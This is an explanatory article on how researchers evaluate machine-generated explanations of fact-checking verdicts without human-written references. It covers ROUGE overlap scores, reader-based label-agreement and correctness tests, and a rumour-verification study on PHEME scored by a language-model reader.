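# Evaluating generated explanations of fact-checking verdicts when no human-written explanations exist

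## What can an explanation be scored against when nobody has written a correct one?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim, meaning a published statement about the world, is true. The software compares the claim with evidence, which is any material that bears on it, such as news articles, official statistics, encyclopedia pages or replies to the post that made the claim. A model called the verifier then predicts a veracity label, the verdict on the claim. Many systems also generate a short text that explains the verdict. Most claims have no human-written explanation, so the generated text usually can't be graded in the obvious way, by comparing it with one.

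Fact-checking systems use different sets of labels. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, describe schemes ranging from true and false to the graded scales journalists use. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, for example, has six grades, from "true" to "pants on fire". Guo and colleagues often prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because many systems do not assess whether the evidence itself is reliable. Augenstein (2021), in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, writes that a verifier predicts a claim's veracity relative to certain documents and cannot detect when an important document is missing.

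Explanations are also useful because a bare "false" often fails to persuade anybody. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English. The evidence states that Brian Helgeland directed the film and holds only US citizenship. The verdict is "false", and a suitable explanation is that Helgeland, who directed the film, is American. Explanations have nonetheless received less attention than verdicts. Guo and colleagues made this complaint in 2021, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) repeats it, although some researchers have already moved on to generating entire fact-checking articles.

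### A finished report or a thread of replies

What an explanation can contain depends on what the system has to read. In some research, the system starts from a fact-check that a journalist has already completed. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses LIAR-PLUS, a collection of PolitiFact verdicts. One claim in it is that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. The journalist's report covers the size of that spill, two more large spills in 1970, and three scientists' opinion that a spill's volume has little to do with the damage it causes. PolitiFact rated the claim half-true. Such reports average 904 words, and each ends with the journalist's own summary, which averages 89 words. Explaining the verdict therefore means shortening the report, and the journalist's summary serves as the reference for a good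 explanation. Guo and colleagues object that this set-up is unrealistic, since a system facing a new claim has no finished fact-check to shorten.

Rumour verification starts much earlier. A rumour is an unverified story in circulation, usually on social media, and the only evidence may be the replies to it. One reply that Guo and colleagues quote from a rumour dataset consists of two usernames, the words "yes indeed" and a sad face. A verifier has to combine dozens of such replies into a label, typically true, false or unverified. Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, point out that when a rumour first appears, the news reports that could settle it may not exist yet. An explanation drawn from the thread can then report only who believes the story, who doubts it and what they offer in support, so if the crowd is wrong,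 even an accurate summary will point to the wrong verdict.

### Why the reference texts are missing

A gold explanation is a human-written explanation used as the reference for scoring generated ones. Nine of the twelve fact-checking datasets that Eldifrawi and colleagues list as examples have no justified verdicts. Cost is part of the reason, since a professional may need hours or days to check one claim, and somebody then has to write up the reasoning. For breaking news, more money wouldn't help, because nobody can write a well-founded explanation while the facts are still unknown.

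Some datasets also lack explanations because they were built for other purposes. FEVER, one of the largest, holds 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Its builders wanted to train systems to find evidence and predict labels, so they recorded only those. Writing explanations would have added a great deal of work without helping that goal. Later researchers have used machines to supply the missing explanations. Bilal and colleagues mention an extension of FEVER with explanations generated by the language model GPT-3. A system that scores well against those explanations writes like GPT-3, but that doesn't establish whether its explanations are good.

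### What overlap scores measure

Where gold explanations do exist, the usual yardstick is ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words that occur in both texts, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each count yields a precision (the share of the generated text that also occurs in the reference) and a recall (the share of the reference that the generated text recovers). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 it simplifies to

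F1 = 2 × (shared units) / (units in the reference + units in the generated text).

Suppose the gold explanation is "the gas company found no leak under the bridge" and a system generates "the gas company found a leak under the bridge". The texts share eight of their nine words, so ROUGE-1 is 16/18, or 0.89. They share six of their eight word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. Both scores are high, although the generated text means the opposite of the gold explanation. Another system generates "engineers checked the pipes and everything was sealed", which is close to the correct meaning but shares only a single "the" with the gold explanation. Its ROUGE-1 is 2/17, about 0.12, and its ROUGE-2 is zero.

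Such failures are less stark with real explanations, which are longer, but they do occur. Atanasova and colleagues compared two systems that build an explanation by picking four sentences from the journalist's report. The first was trained only to imitate PolitiFact's summaries, while the second was also trained to predict the verdict. The first had the higher ROUGE-1 score, 35.70 against 35.13 out of 100, but three people who ranked the explanations for 40 claims preferred the second for coverage and overall quality. The usable range of scores is narrow, since taking the first four sentences of the report gives 28.11 and choosing sentences with PolitiFact's summary in view gives only 43.57.

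The people who ranked the explanations did not agree with one another very well, so their ranking alone is weak evidence against ROUGE. One individual case is more convincing. A politician had claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The gold summary used some of its few words on the politician's campaign. The system trained to imitate gold summaries selected sentences that resembled this one and mostly repeated the claim. The jointly trained system included the figure needed to check the claim, which was that 699,924 trials, slightly more than half, had been cancelled, but it received the lower ROUGE score.

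Using a single reference is also a problem. The instructions for checking explanations in *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) allow that different explanations of one verdict may use different sufficient subsets of the evidence. If a claim fails for two independent reasons, an explanation that gives either reason is complete, but the two explanations may have almost no words in common.

### Judging the text or judging its use

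ROUGE is an intrinsic metric. Intrinsic evaluation scores a text by its own properties or its similarity to a reference, while extrinsic evaluation scores it by how well it serves a further task. In a questionnaire for documenting evaluations, reproduced in *QFrBLiMP* (2025), an evaluation counts as extrinsic if the evaluator considers the output's effect on something outside the system, such as a user's performance.

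Intrinsic evaluation does not require a reference explanation. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT-4 ranks the explanations from four methods for coverage, soundness and readability. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), twelve people rank 120 explanations on criteria that include helpfulness. Such rankings are easy to collect, but they can vary between judges. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Atanasova and colleagues' three judges reached 0.32 on overall quality, 0.26 on coverage and slightly below 0 on whether an explanation contained contradictions.

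An extrinsic test gives people a task to do with the explanation. For *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, crowd workers judged whether statements were true. Some saw the statement alone, some saw it with a generated explanation, and some with a reference explanation. Comparing the groups shows whether the generated explanations changed the workers' judgements.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the cost of such tests as "very high" and their duration as months, but rates their validity above that of every other method. A much cheaper version is a single multiple-choice question: given this claim and this explanation, which verdict does the explanation point to? Bilal and colleagues chose it because their rumours had no gold explanations. It is cheaper because the further task is reduced to recovering a label, which a reader can do without learning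 anything else from the text.

### Three labels to compare

The reader is the person or model that answers the question, and the answer is the signalled label, *s*, which can be any veracity label or none. The other two labels are the verifier's prediction, *m*, and the true label, *t*, which comes from whoever eventually settled the claim's veracity. These labels give three measures.

- Informativeness asks whether *s* exists at all.
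- Label agreement asks whether *s* = *m*.
- Correctness asks whether *s* = *t*.

Informativeness, label agreement and correctness can all be scored without a gold explanation. Informativeness requires only the reader, and label agreement also requires the verifier's output. Correctness requires human verdicts, but a one-word verdict is far easier to get than a paragraph of reasoning, and datasets without explanations generally include verdicts.

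Suppose somebody posts that the Marlow Street bridge has closed because of a gas leak. The police later confirm that they closed it for a film shoot, so *t* is "false". A system might generate these four explanations from the replies, shown with their scores under two verifiers.

| Explanation | *s* | Correct? | Agrees if *m* is "false"? | Agrees if *m* is "true"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The gas company has found no leak, and users can see a film crew on the bridge. | false | yes | yes | no |
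| B. Several users near the bridge smell gas, and one has photographed a repair van. | true | no | no | yes |
| C. Nobody in the thread gives a source, and most users are asking for one. | unverified | no | no | no |
| D. Users are complaining about the traffic in town. | none | no | no | no |

C and D are easy to confuse. C states that there is no evidence, which is informative because "unverified" is one of the available labels, whereas D has no bearing on the leak.

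In the last column, the verifier is wrong, and explanation B agrees with its mistaken verdict. B may help an engineer find the error by showing why the verifier predicted "true", but it would leave an ordinary reader believing in a gas leak. Explanation A is correct but disagrees with the verifier, so a reader who saw it below the verdict "true" would have good information but no idea how the verifier reached that verdict. Which failure is worse depends on what the explanation is for. Guo and colleagues favor the engineer's use. For them, a good justification reflects the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is right.

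These cases are common because verifiers make many mistakes. Atanasova and colleagues' best verifier without access to the gold summaries reached a macro F1 (the average of per-label F1 scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.323 over six labels. If every explanation agreed with its verifier, the share of explanations that support the correct label would equal the verifier's accuracy, so with a poor verifier many would support a wrong one.

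How often *s* and *m* differ depends partly on how engineers connect the components. Eldifrawi and colleagues note that the verdict and the explanation can contradict each other when separate processes produce them. Some designs prevent this by passing the verdict to the component that writes the explanation.

The label agreement percentage also depends on which explanations are counted. If 60 of 100 explanations are informative and 30 of those match the verifier's label, agreement is 30 per cent of all explanations or 50 per cent of the informative ones. Either figure is reasonable to report.

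The names vary even more than the denominators. Bilal and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" when *s* = *m* and "unfaithful" when it signals some other label. In *REFLEX* (2025), "misleadingness" is a graded comparison of the explanation with *t*, while "informativeness" means that the text adds new background, which is unrelated to whether *s* exists. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, "soundness" includes whether an explanation supports its own label, which is close to *s* = *m*.

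### Why agreement is only a stand-in for faithfulness

"Faithful" has an older and more demanding meaning in research on explaining models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whatever the model did. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs with the explanation's help.

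Label agreement checks whether an explanation supports the verifier's verdict, but faithfulness also depends on whether it reflects how the verifier reached that verdict. Suppose the verifier labelled the bridge rumour "false" because the account that posted it was new and had few followers. Explanation A, with its gas company and film crew, agrees with that label, is correct, and would seem plausible to most people, but it contains none of the verifier's reasons. Guo and colleagues warn that systems which generate free text can produce explanations that are plausible given the decision but unrelated to the process behind it. Detecting such explanations requires information about the verifier beyond its final label, which *s* and *m* don't provide.

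## How did the verdict a reader draws become a measure of an explanation?

The idea of judging a text by what its reader concludes predates automated fact-checking. It comes from research on automatic summarisation, where evaluators had similar trouble with reference summaries. Mani, House and colleagues (1999) note in *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* that even people asked only to pick out a document's key sentences often chose different ones.

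### Sorting articles by their summaries

In *A Proposal for Task-based Evaluation of Text Summarization Systems*, Hand (1997) wrote that all evaluation of summarisers so far had come from the developers of individual systems, who usually wanted to improve how those systems selected sentences. Hand described a plan to test several systems on tasks that resembled their users' work. This plan became SUMMAC, a trial the US government completed in May 1998. Sixteen systems took part, and 51 professional information analysts each spent 16 to 20 hours as readers.

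One SUMMAC task closely resembles the multiple-choice question that fact-checking researchers now use. An analyst read either a full newspaper article or a summary of one, without being told which, and assigned it to one of five topics or to "none of the above". Mani and colleagues then compared the choice with an existing judgement of the full article.

Analysts who saw full articles reached an F1 score of 0.50. With summaries a tenth as long, they reached 0.43, which was not a statistically significant drop, and their average decision time fell from 43 seconds to 25. Even 0.50 is a poor score for people who had the whole article, and seven analysts who sorted the same full articles agreed unanimously on only 19.5 per cent of them. The analysts were too inconsistent for the task to separate the 14 systems entered, none of which was significantly better than any other. The simple baseline,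 the first tenth of each article, didn't help either, because a bug gave every analyst the same 20 weak extracts.

SUMMAC had more success with a narrower task, in which the summariser received a topic in advance and the analyst only had to decide whether the document was relevant to it. F1 was 0.67 with full articles and 0.64 with summaries of unrestricted length, and the best and worst systems (0.72 and 0.56) did differ significantly. Fact-checking explanations are more like these summaries, since the system receives the claim before it writes the explanation.

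In SUMMAC, "informativeness" has a different meaning from the one in fact-checking. Evaluators wrote questions about a topic, marked the answers in the source article, and scored each summary by the share of answers it contained. If a summary answers three of five questions fully and one partially, its strict score is 0.6 and its lenient score, which counts the partial answer as half, is 0.7. When a program scored the summaries by word overlap with the marked answers, its scores had a correlation above 0.97 with the human evaluators' scores. So overlap can work well when the reference contains only the information a summary needs, but an ordinary gold explanation also contains background, transitions and other material its writer found interesting.

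*TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000), an overview by the American standards agency NIST, recommends SUMMAC's methods for other language technologies that have many acceptable outputs and no automatic way to compare them. Explanations of verdicts fit that description. To adapt the sorting task, an evaluator replaces the topics with veracity labels and keeps "none of the above" for explanations that point to no label. The adapted task differs from the original because a careful reader can settle an article's topic from the full text alone, whereas a claim's truth depends on the world.

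### Two annotators and a PolitiFact claim

Atanasova and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2020, in what they describe as the first study of generated veracity explanations. They used LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 statements. After they removed statements with very short reports, 10,146 remained for training, 1,278 for validation and 1,255 for testing. The dataset's builders had already deleted from PolitiFact's summaries any sentences that contained the label or a similar word, which limits label leakage.

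To train their two sentence-picking models, Atanasova and colleagues first searched each report for the four sentences with the highest ROUGE-2 score against PolitiFact's summary. One model, which they call extractive, learned only to pick those sentences. The joint model learned to predict the verdict as well, with some of its internal layers shared between the two tasks. Its training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

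total loss = 0.9 × explanation loss + 0.1 × veracity loss.

The unequal weights brought the two losses to roughly the same scale. Joint training raised the macro F1 for verdicts only slightly, from 0.313 to 0.323. ROUGE-2 was 13.51 for the extractive model and 12.90 for the joint model.

For the reader test, annotators labelled a claim using one explanation from PolitiFact, the extractive model or the joint model. They chose true or false, or reported that the explanation did not contain enough information. Two annotators judged each explanation.

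| Outcome | PolitiFact's summary | Joint model | Extractive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the correct label | 40.3% | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| Both chose the wrong label | 6.4% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Both found too little information | 6.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| They disagreed | 46.8% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.269 | 0.345 | 0.399 |

Atanasova and colleagues call this a test of informativeness, but the top row measures correctness, and the verifier's own prediction plays no part.

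The annotators agreed on the correct label more often with the joint model's explanations than with the extractive model's, and they less often agreed on a wrong label or were both unable to choose one. But the sample is small. The percentages fit 80 explanations per model, which would mean 24 correct against 19, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The annotators struggled with PolitiFact's full six-grade scale, and agreement on the correct grade fell to 20.8 per cent for PolitiFact's summaries, 16.3 per cent for the joint model and 13.8 per cent for the extractive model, the same order as before.

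The kappa values run in the opposite order. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the extractive model, the annotators gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.399 implies that chance alone would have produced about 33 per cent agreement, because (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) is about 0.40. But in a large part of that 60 per cent, both annotators found too little information, which is easy to agree on. PolitiFact's summaries usually gave annotators enough to form an opinion, which left more room for disagreement, perhaps especially when a claim was half-true and they had to call it true or false. High agreement between readers therefore doesn't show that an explanation is good, and a score based only on answers that both readers share discards nearly half of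 the data on the best texts.

### Why ROUGE preferred the other model

The extractive model had an advantage on ROUGE because it was trained only to select the sentences with the highest ROUGE-2 scores. The joint model had to balance selecting those sentences against selecting the ones that helped it predict the verdict, which were not always the same.

Another experiment by Atanasova and colleagues suggests that they weren't the same. A verifier trained on PolitiFact's own summaries reached a macro F1 of 0.443. One trained on the report sentences that best matched those summaries reached only 0.300, slightly less than the 0.313 from the whole report. PolitiFact's summaries evidently contain a lot of information about the verdict, and much of it is lost when a program selects report sentences by the words they share with the summary.

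The two measures don't always conflict. One claim was that Representative Gwen Moore had missed nearly 17 per cent of House votes in a quarter and was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress. The extractive model's explanation ended with a journalist's question about whether Moore really was the most absent, and left it unanswered. The joint model selected the sentence with the answer, that her missed votes put her at the top of the state's eight-member delegation. Its explanation also had the higher ROUGE score, because PolitiFact's summary contained the same information.

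The average gap in ROUGE-2 was only 0.61 points out of 100, so I'm reluctant to treat these results as proof that overlap scores systematically conflict with readers' judgments.

### Guessing the model's verdict

*ProoFVer* (2021) instead measures label agreement for a verifier that writes a small logical proof. The system divides a claim into pieces, pairs each with a piece of evidence and states how the two are related. For the claim "Southampton F.C. is a soccer team", it matches the club's name to the same name in the evidence and notes that "is a soccer team" follows from "is a professional association football club". A fixed rule then turns the sequence of relations into a label, here "supported". Because the label comes from the proof, *ProoFVer* describes the proofs as faithful by construction.

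Fifteen people who didn't know the rule tried to predict the system's label for 60 claims. They were right 81.67 per cent of the time when shown a proof with plain English phrases in place of the logical symbols, and 69.44 per cent of the time when shown five retrieved evidence sentences instead. The proofs helped most when the system had predicted "supported" (91.67 against 73.33 per cent) or "refuted" (86.67 against 70 per cent). They barely helped for "not enough info" (66.67 against 65 per cent), partly because people filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge. Some of the phrases, such as "Evidence span refutes claim span", also come close to stating the verdict, which is a form of label leakage.

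A reader could misjudge even a proof of this kind, as one of the system's mistakes shows. The claim was that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, and the evidence described it as a comedy drama. The proof contained two negations, which cancelled each other under the rule, so the system predicted "supported". A reader who saw evidence refuting both parts of the claim would probably answer "refuted", which is the correct verdict on the claim but the wrong prediction of the system's label.

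*QA-NatVer* (2023) repeated the test with a newer proof system and six readers. The readers predicted the system's label in 90 per cent of cases, against 76.9 per cent for ProoFVer. In the earlier test, with different readers and claims, ProoFVer had scored almost five points higher, so small differences between such studies mean little.

### Replacing the reader with a classifier

*Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News* (Kazemi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used trained classifiers as readers and compared two ways to generate explanations. Biased TextRank selects sentences that are central to an article and similar to the claim or question, without training on example explanations. The other method trains GPT-2, an early language model, on examples to write new text.

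On LIAR-PLUS, Biased TextRank scored higher than GPT-2 on ROUGE-1, 30.90 against 24.01. GPT-2 sometimes wrote explanations that nobody could draw a verdict from. For a claim that nearly half of Oregon's children are poor, it wrote that the share was "not half yet" and then "actually closer to half". Biased TextRank selected a sentence that put the share at about a quarter under the federal definition.

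The classifier test used a different dataset, 1,650 reviews from a website that rates health journalism. Reviewers there answer questions about each news article, such as whether it discusses the costs and harms of a treatment, and explain their answers. GPT-2 scored slightly higher than Biased TextRank on ROUGE-1 against those written explanations, 20.02 to 19.41. Kazemi and colleagues then trained a classifier for each of nine questions to predict from the generated text whether the reviewer had rated the article satisfactory on that point. The classifiers were more accurate with Biased TextRank's text (65.7 per cent) than with GPT-2's (64.4 per cent).

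Both gaps are small. A fifth of the reviews were set aside for testing, so 1.3 percentage points is about four articles per question. Kazemi and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, and the F1 scores for satisfactory answers differ more, at 56.69 against 49.04. But they give no result for a classifier that sees no explanation, so it is unclear how much either text helped. The labels are also ratings of journalism. An article can discuss a treatment's costs satisfactorily and get its benefits wrong, so these figures don't show whether an explanation conveys a claim's veracity.

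GPT-2 may have done worse with the classifiers because Kazemi and colleagues trained it only on cases with satisfactory ratings. They left out the other articles because these often lacked the relevant information. GPT-2 therefore had no examples of an explanation for a bad rating. It could learn the reviewers' vocabulary, which helps with ROUGE, and still write much the same kind of text for good and bad articles.

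The choice of reference mattered more than either of these gaps. For 50 articles, annotators marked the sentences relevant to each question. Biased TextRank scored 23.54 on ROUGE-1 against those sentences, and GPT-2 scored 15.74. Biased TextRank copies sentences from the article, so it naturally does well against a reference made of sentences from the same article.

### Explanations as training material

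Researchers have also given generated explanations to the verifier itself. According to Bilal and colleagues, Stammbach and Ash created the e-FEVER dataset in 2020 by showing GPT-3 a few examples and having it generate explanations for FEVER. Stammbach and Ash found that giving a verifier such explanations as input can improve its F1 score. *Predicting and Explaining Truthfulness* (2021) reports that verdicts and explanations fit together better when a system generates them jointly. It also reports that explanations helped people spot misinformation and made them more sceptical of claims, which helps when claims are false but could hurt when they are true.

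*Improving the fact-checking performance of language models* (Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that relies almost entirely on generated text. A large language model sorts the evidence for a claim into supporting and refuting sentences, then writes one justification for each side. A smaller model, RoBERTa or XLNet, learns to predict the verdict from the claim and both justifications. On RAW-FC, a dataset of 2,012 claims with three labels, the best version reached a macro F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier system. On LIAR-RAW, which has six labels, it reached 0.54, compared with 0.42.

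When Kumar and colleagues removed both justifications, the scores fell by about half, to roughly 0.46 on RAW-FC and 0.24 on LIAR-RAW. The scores also depended heavily on which language model had written the justifications. On RAW-FC, RoBERTa scored 0.88 with justifications from Llama but only 0.49 with those from Gemma, hardly more than without any. Yet Gemma's justifications had the highest ROUGE-2 score against the gold explanations. This conflict between overlap and usefulness is much larger than in the two earlier studies.

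However, 0.88 does not measure how well an explanation supports a verdict, because the system writes a case for each side before it has a verdict. The smaller model's answer then becomes the verdict. A user who received both texts would still have to decide which to believe.

### What people and classifiers notice

A trained classifier can use any pattern that goes with a label, including patterns that no person would accept as a reason. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, the claim was so false that the language model produced no argument for it. The supporting justification was mostly repetition and chatbot pleasantries, such as offers of further help. A classifier trained on enough of these could learn to predict "false" from pleasantries on the supporting side, and its verdict would be correct even though the text explains nothing.

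When Kumar and colleagues prompted large language models to predict verdicts from the two justifications, without training them for the task, the best macro F1 on RAW-FC was 0.43, far below what the trained classifiers reached. These classifiers had probably learned how to weigh the two texts, and perhaps also the quirks of the model that wrote them. Their scores show how much information about the label a program can extract from a text after training on many similar ones, but an ordinary person reads one explanation at a time and has had no such practice.

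Human readers have other weaknesses. They bring outside knowledge, as ProoFVer's readers did, and they disagree with one another. They are also slow, so studies with human readers use dozens of explanations, while a classifier can process a whole test set ten times. But people can report that an explanation gives them too little information to reach a verdict. A classifier limited to "true" and "false" must pick one even when the text is empty, and it will often be right if one label is common. Prompted language models are a compromise, since they are fast, need no training on the explanations and can answer "none", though they may not read as people do.

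### Overlap scores in 2026

Researchers still use word overlap to score explanations. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a fact-checker corrects a model's reasoning step by step. It compares the resulting explanations with ones written by professionals, using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. On ExClaim, a dataset of 987 claims, the model working alone had an F1 score of 0.17 for verdicts, and the system raised it to 0.28. ROUGE-L rose from 0.21 to 0.23 and BERTScore from 0.86 to 0.87.

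Such small changes could mean that the explanations hardly improved or that the scores are too insensitive to reflect the improvement. On a second dataset, of 172 claims that are neither wholly true nor wholly false, ordinary dialogue with the model scored higher than the new system on ROUGE-L (0.18 against 0.13) but lower on F1 for verdicts (0.28 against 0.32). Sahnan and colleagues also had a language model grade a sample of explanations for correctness and comprehensibility, again using the professionals' texts as references. None of these automatic scores involves a reader inferring a verdict from the explanation, and all of them require someone to have already written a good explanation.

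## How are explanations scored on rumours with no gold explanations?

Bilal and colleagues work with rumours that have no gold explanations, and they build each explanation in two steps. An attribution method estimates how much each reply contributed to the verifier's prediction, and a summariser turns the replies that contributed most into a short text. They call these explanations model-centric because they draw on the posts that influenced the verifier's prediction. A language model then serves as the reader.

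### Rumours from five news events

The rumours come from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations that Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues built and described in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2016). They followed news events as these unfolded and picked out widely shared posts, which for most of the large events meant at least 100 retweets. Journalists on the team decided which posts had introduced a rumour, grouped the posts that told the same story, and labelled each story true, false or unverified. They did this once the facts had become clear, so they knew far more than the people who had replied at the time. Each thread, meaning a post and all its replies, has the label of its story.

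Bilal and colleagues used the five largest events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings plane crash and the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. Zubiaga and colleagues counted 2,107 rumour threads for these five. The public release has 1,972 rumours, of which 1,008 are true, 393 false and 571 unverified, according to *ISBC* (2026), a paper on text representation that uses the same data.

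The mix of labels varies widely between events. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, list 329 true, 72 false and 69 unverified rumours for Ottawa, but 10 true, 8 false and 266 unverified for Ferguson. This variation makes PHEME's usual test hard, because researchers train a verifier on four events and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each event. A verifier that has learned from the other four events that most rumours turn out true is then tested on Ferguson, where 94 per cent are unverified. A working system would face the same problem, since a new crisis will differ from the ones it was trained on.

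People also find these rumours hard to label. One of the *All-in-one* researchers, who had no training as a journalist, labelled the stories and matched the journalists' labels on only 60 to 65 per cent of them.

### The verifier

Bilal and colleagues' verifier treats a thread as a graph, with a node for each post and a link between each reply and the post it answers. Each node starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the post's meaning. The verifier passes information along the links, from the original post down to the replies and back up, and combines the results into a label.

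The verifier also receives information about stance, meaning whether a post supports, denies, questions or merely comments on the rumour. People had labelled stance in only a small part of PHEME, so Bilal and colleagues trained another model on that part and used it to label the rest.

Stance information raised the macro F1 from 0.405 to 0.434, level with the best earlier system. On the released data, a verifier that always answered "true" would score about 0.23. This one has therefore learned something, but it is still weak, and many of the explanations are for wrong verdicts. Its scores on the five individual events range from 0.208 for Ferguson to 0.403 for Germanwings. All are below 0.434, presumably because the overall score pools the predictions before averaging over labels.

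### Scoring each post's importance

Bilal and colleagues tried two attribution methods to find out which posts mattered. Both work on an already trained verifier and score every number in every post's embedding.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input that contains no information and moves in small steps towards the real input. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how much the verifier's output would change if one number changed slightly. For number *j* in the embedding of post *i*, with real value *x* and baseline value *b*, the attribution is

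*e*ᵢⱼ = (*x* − *b*) × (average gradient for that number along the path).

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the input. The method adds one part to various combinations of the others, records how much the output changes each time, and averages the changes.

Nobody can read the individual numbers in an embedding, so Bilal and colleagues add up the attributions for each post. With *n* numbers in the embedding, the importance of post *p*ᵢ is

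*f*(*p*ᵢ) = *e*ᵢ₁ + *e*ᵢ₂ + … + *e*ᵢₙ.

Suppose an embedding had only four numbers. A post with attributions of 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 would have an importance of 0.40, their sum, so on balance it pushed the verifier towards its prediction. A post with attributions of 0.10, −0.25, 0.05 and −0.05 would have an importance of −0.15, so on balance it pushed the verifier away from its prediction.

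For each thread, Bilal and colleagues rank the posts with positive scores and give the summariser the top 25 per cent, the top 50 per cent or all of them. On average, the top quarter accounts for 75 per cent of the total importance and the top half for 93 per cent.

The summariser therefore never receives the posts that counted against the verdict. That is reasonable if the aim is to show why the verifier reached its verdict, but it is a problem when the summary describes what "the majority" of users think, because readers would naturally take that to mean the majority of the thread.

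The two methods differ most in speed. For a thread of 15 posts, Integrated Gradients took half a second and Shapley values took 2,011 seconds, or about 34 minutes. At those rates, scoring the 1,233 threads in the evaluation would take about ten minutes with Integrated Gradients and four weeks with Shapley values.

### Ten kinds of explanation

Combining three selections of posts with two attribution methods gives six model-centric summaries. They are written by BART, a language model that Bilal and colleagues trained further on groups of tweets. Each summary follows a template, giving the main story and then the majority opinion. There were no fact-checking explanations to train the model on.

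They compared these summaries with four simpler explanations. Two are single replies, one scored as most important by each attribution method. The third is the reply closest in meaning to the claim, and the fourth is a summary of the whole thread by a version of BART trained on news articles. The third and fourth are model-independent, meaning they use nothing from the verifier.

### The question

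The reader was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI froze in March 2023. It received a claim, an explanation and four possible answers, each with a description of when to choose it. The last column below shows how each answer would count if the verifier had predicted "unverified".

| Answer | When to choose it | Score if the verifier predicted "unverified" |
|---|---|---|
| A. True | The explanation has evidence for the claim or shows users believing it | unfaithful |
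| B. False | It has evidence against the claim or shows users denying it | unfaithful |
| C. Unverified | It states that no evidence exists or shows users doubting the claim | faithful |
| D. Irrelevant | It mentions no evidence, and users don't address whether the claim is true | uninformative |

"Faithful" here is Bilal and colleagues' word for label agreement.

The descriptions give users' beliefs the same weight as evidence. There may be little other information about a rumour, but Zubiaga and colleagues found that Twitter users tended to support rumours of every kind while they were unverified. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that had already been debunked. Denying a claim (B) is also close to doubting it (C), and a summariser can turn one into the other by changing one verb.

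The prompt included ten worked examples: two with the answer "true", two "false", three "unverified" and three "irrelevant". In one, the claim is that three people have died in a shooting, and the explanation repeats this and adds that most users are praying for the attack to end. The answer is "irrelevant", so a repeated claim should not count as evidence. In another, users call the newspaper behind a story untrustworthy, and the answer is "unverified". Bilal and colleagues also tried less detailed prompts, including some without examples, but the longest version gave the best results.

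They set GPT-3.5's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. In a pilot, they had it judge four explanations of one claim three times at each of six temperatures. At zero the answers never changed, and over all 72 trials only four differed from the usual answer. This is good evidence that the model is consistent, but not that it is accurate. Two doctoral students who judged a sample of the explanations disagreed with it about three times in ten.

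Bilal and colleagues chose a frozen version of GPT-3.5 Turbo so that others could repeat the evaluation. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo models, so anyone repeating the study would need a different model as the reader.

### The scores

Bilal and colleagues scored explanations for 1,233 of the 2,107 threads. They left out threads with fewer than ten posts and those in which most posts contained nothing but links or usernames. The results therefore apply to rumours that have already attracted some discussion, and may be too optimistic for the first minutes of a crisis, when every rumour has few replies.

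The table gives percentages of all 1,233 threads, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others and counts only the informative explanations.

| Explanation | Uninformative | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful, of informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important reply (Integrated Gradients) | 67.23 | 21.33 | 11.44 | 34.9 |
| Most important reply (Shapley) | 65.29 | 22.30 | 12.41 | 35.7 |
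| Most similar reply | 30.98 | 43.88 | 25.14 | 36.4 |
| Summary of top 25% (Integrated Gradients) | 23.68 | 46.55 | 29.76 | 39.0 |
| Summary of top 25% (Shapley) | 22.95 | 48.50 | 28.55 | 37.1 |
| Summary of top 50% (Integrated Gradients) | 22.11 | 46.47 | 30.41 | 39.6 |
| Summary of top 50% (Shapley) | 23.60 | 47.20 | 29.20 | 38.2 |
| Summary of all positive posts (Integrated Gradients) | 24.90 | 48.58 | 26.52 | 35.3 |
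| Summary of all positive posts (Shapley) | 23.60 | 48.90 | 27.49 | 36.0 |
| News-style summary of whole thread | 39.17 | 38.28 | 22.55 | 37.1 |

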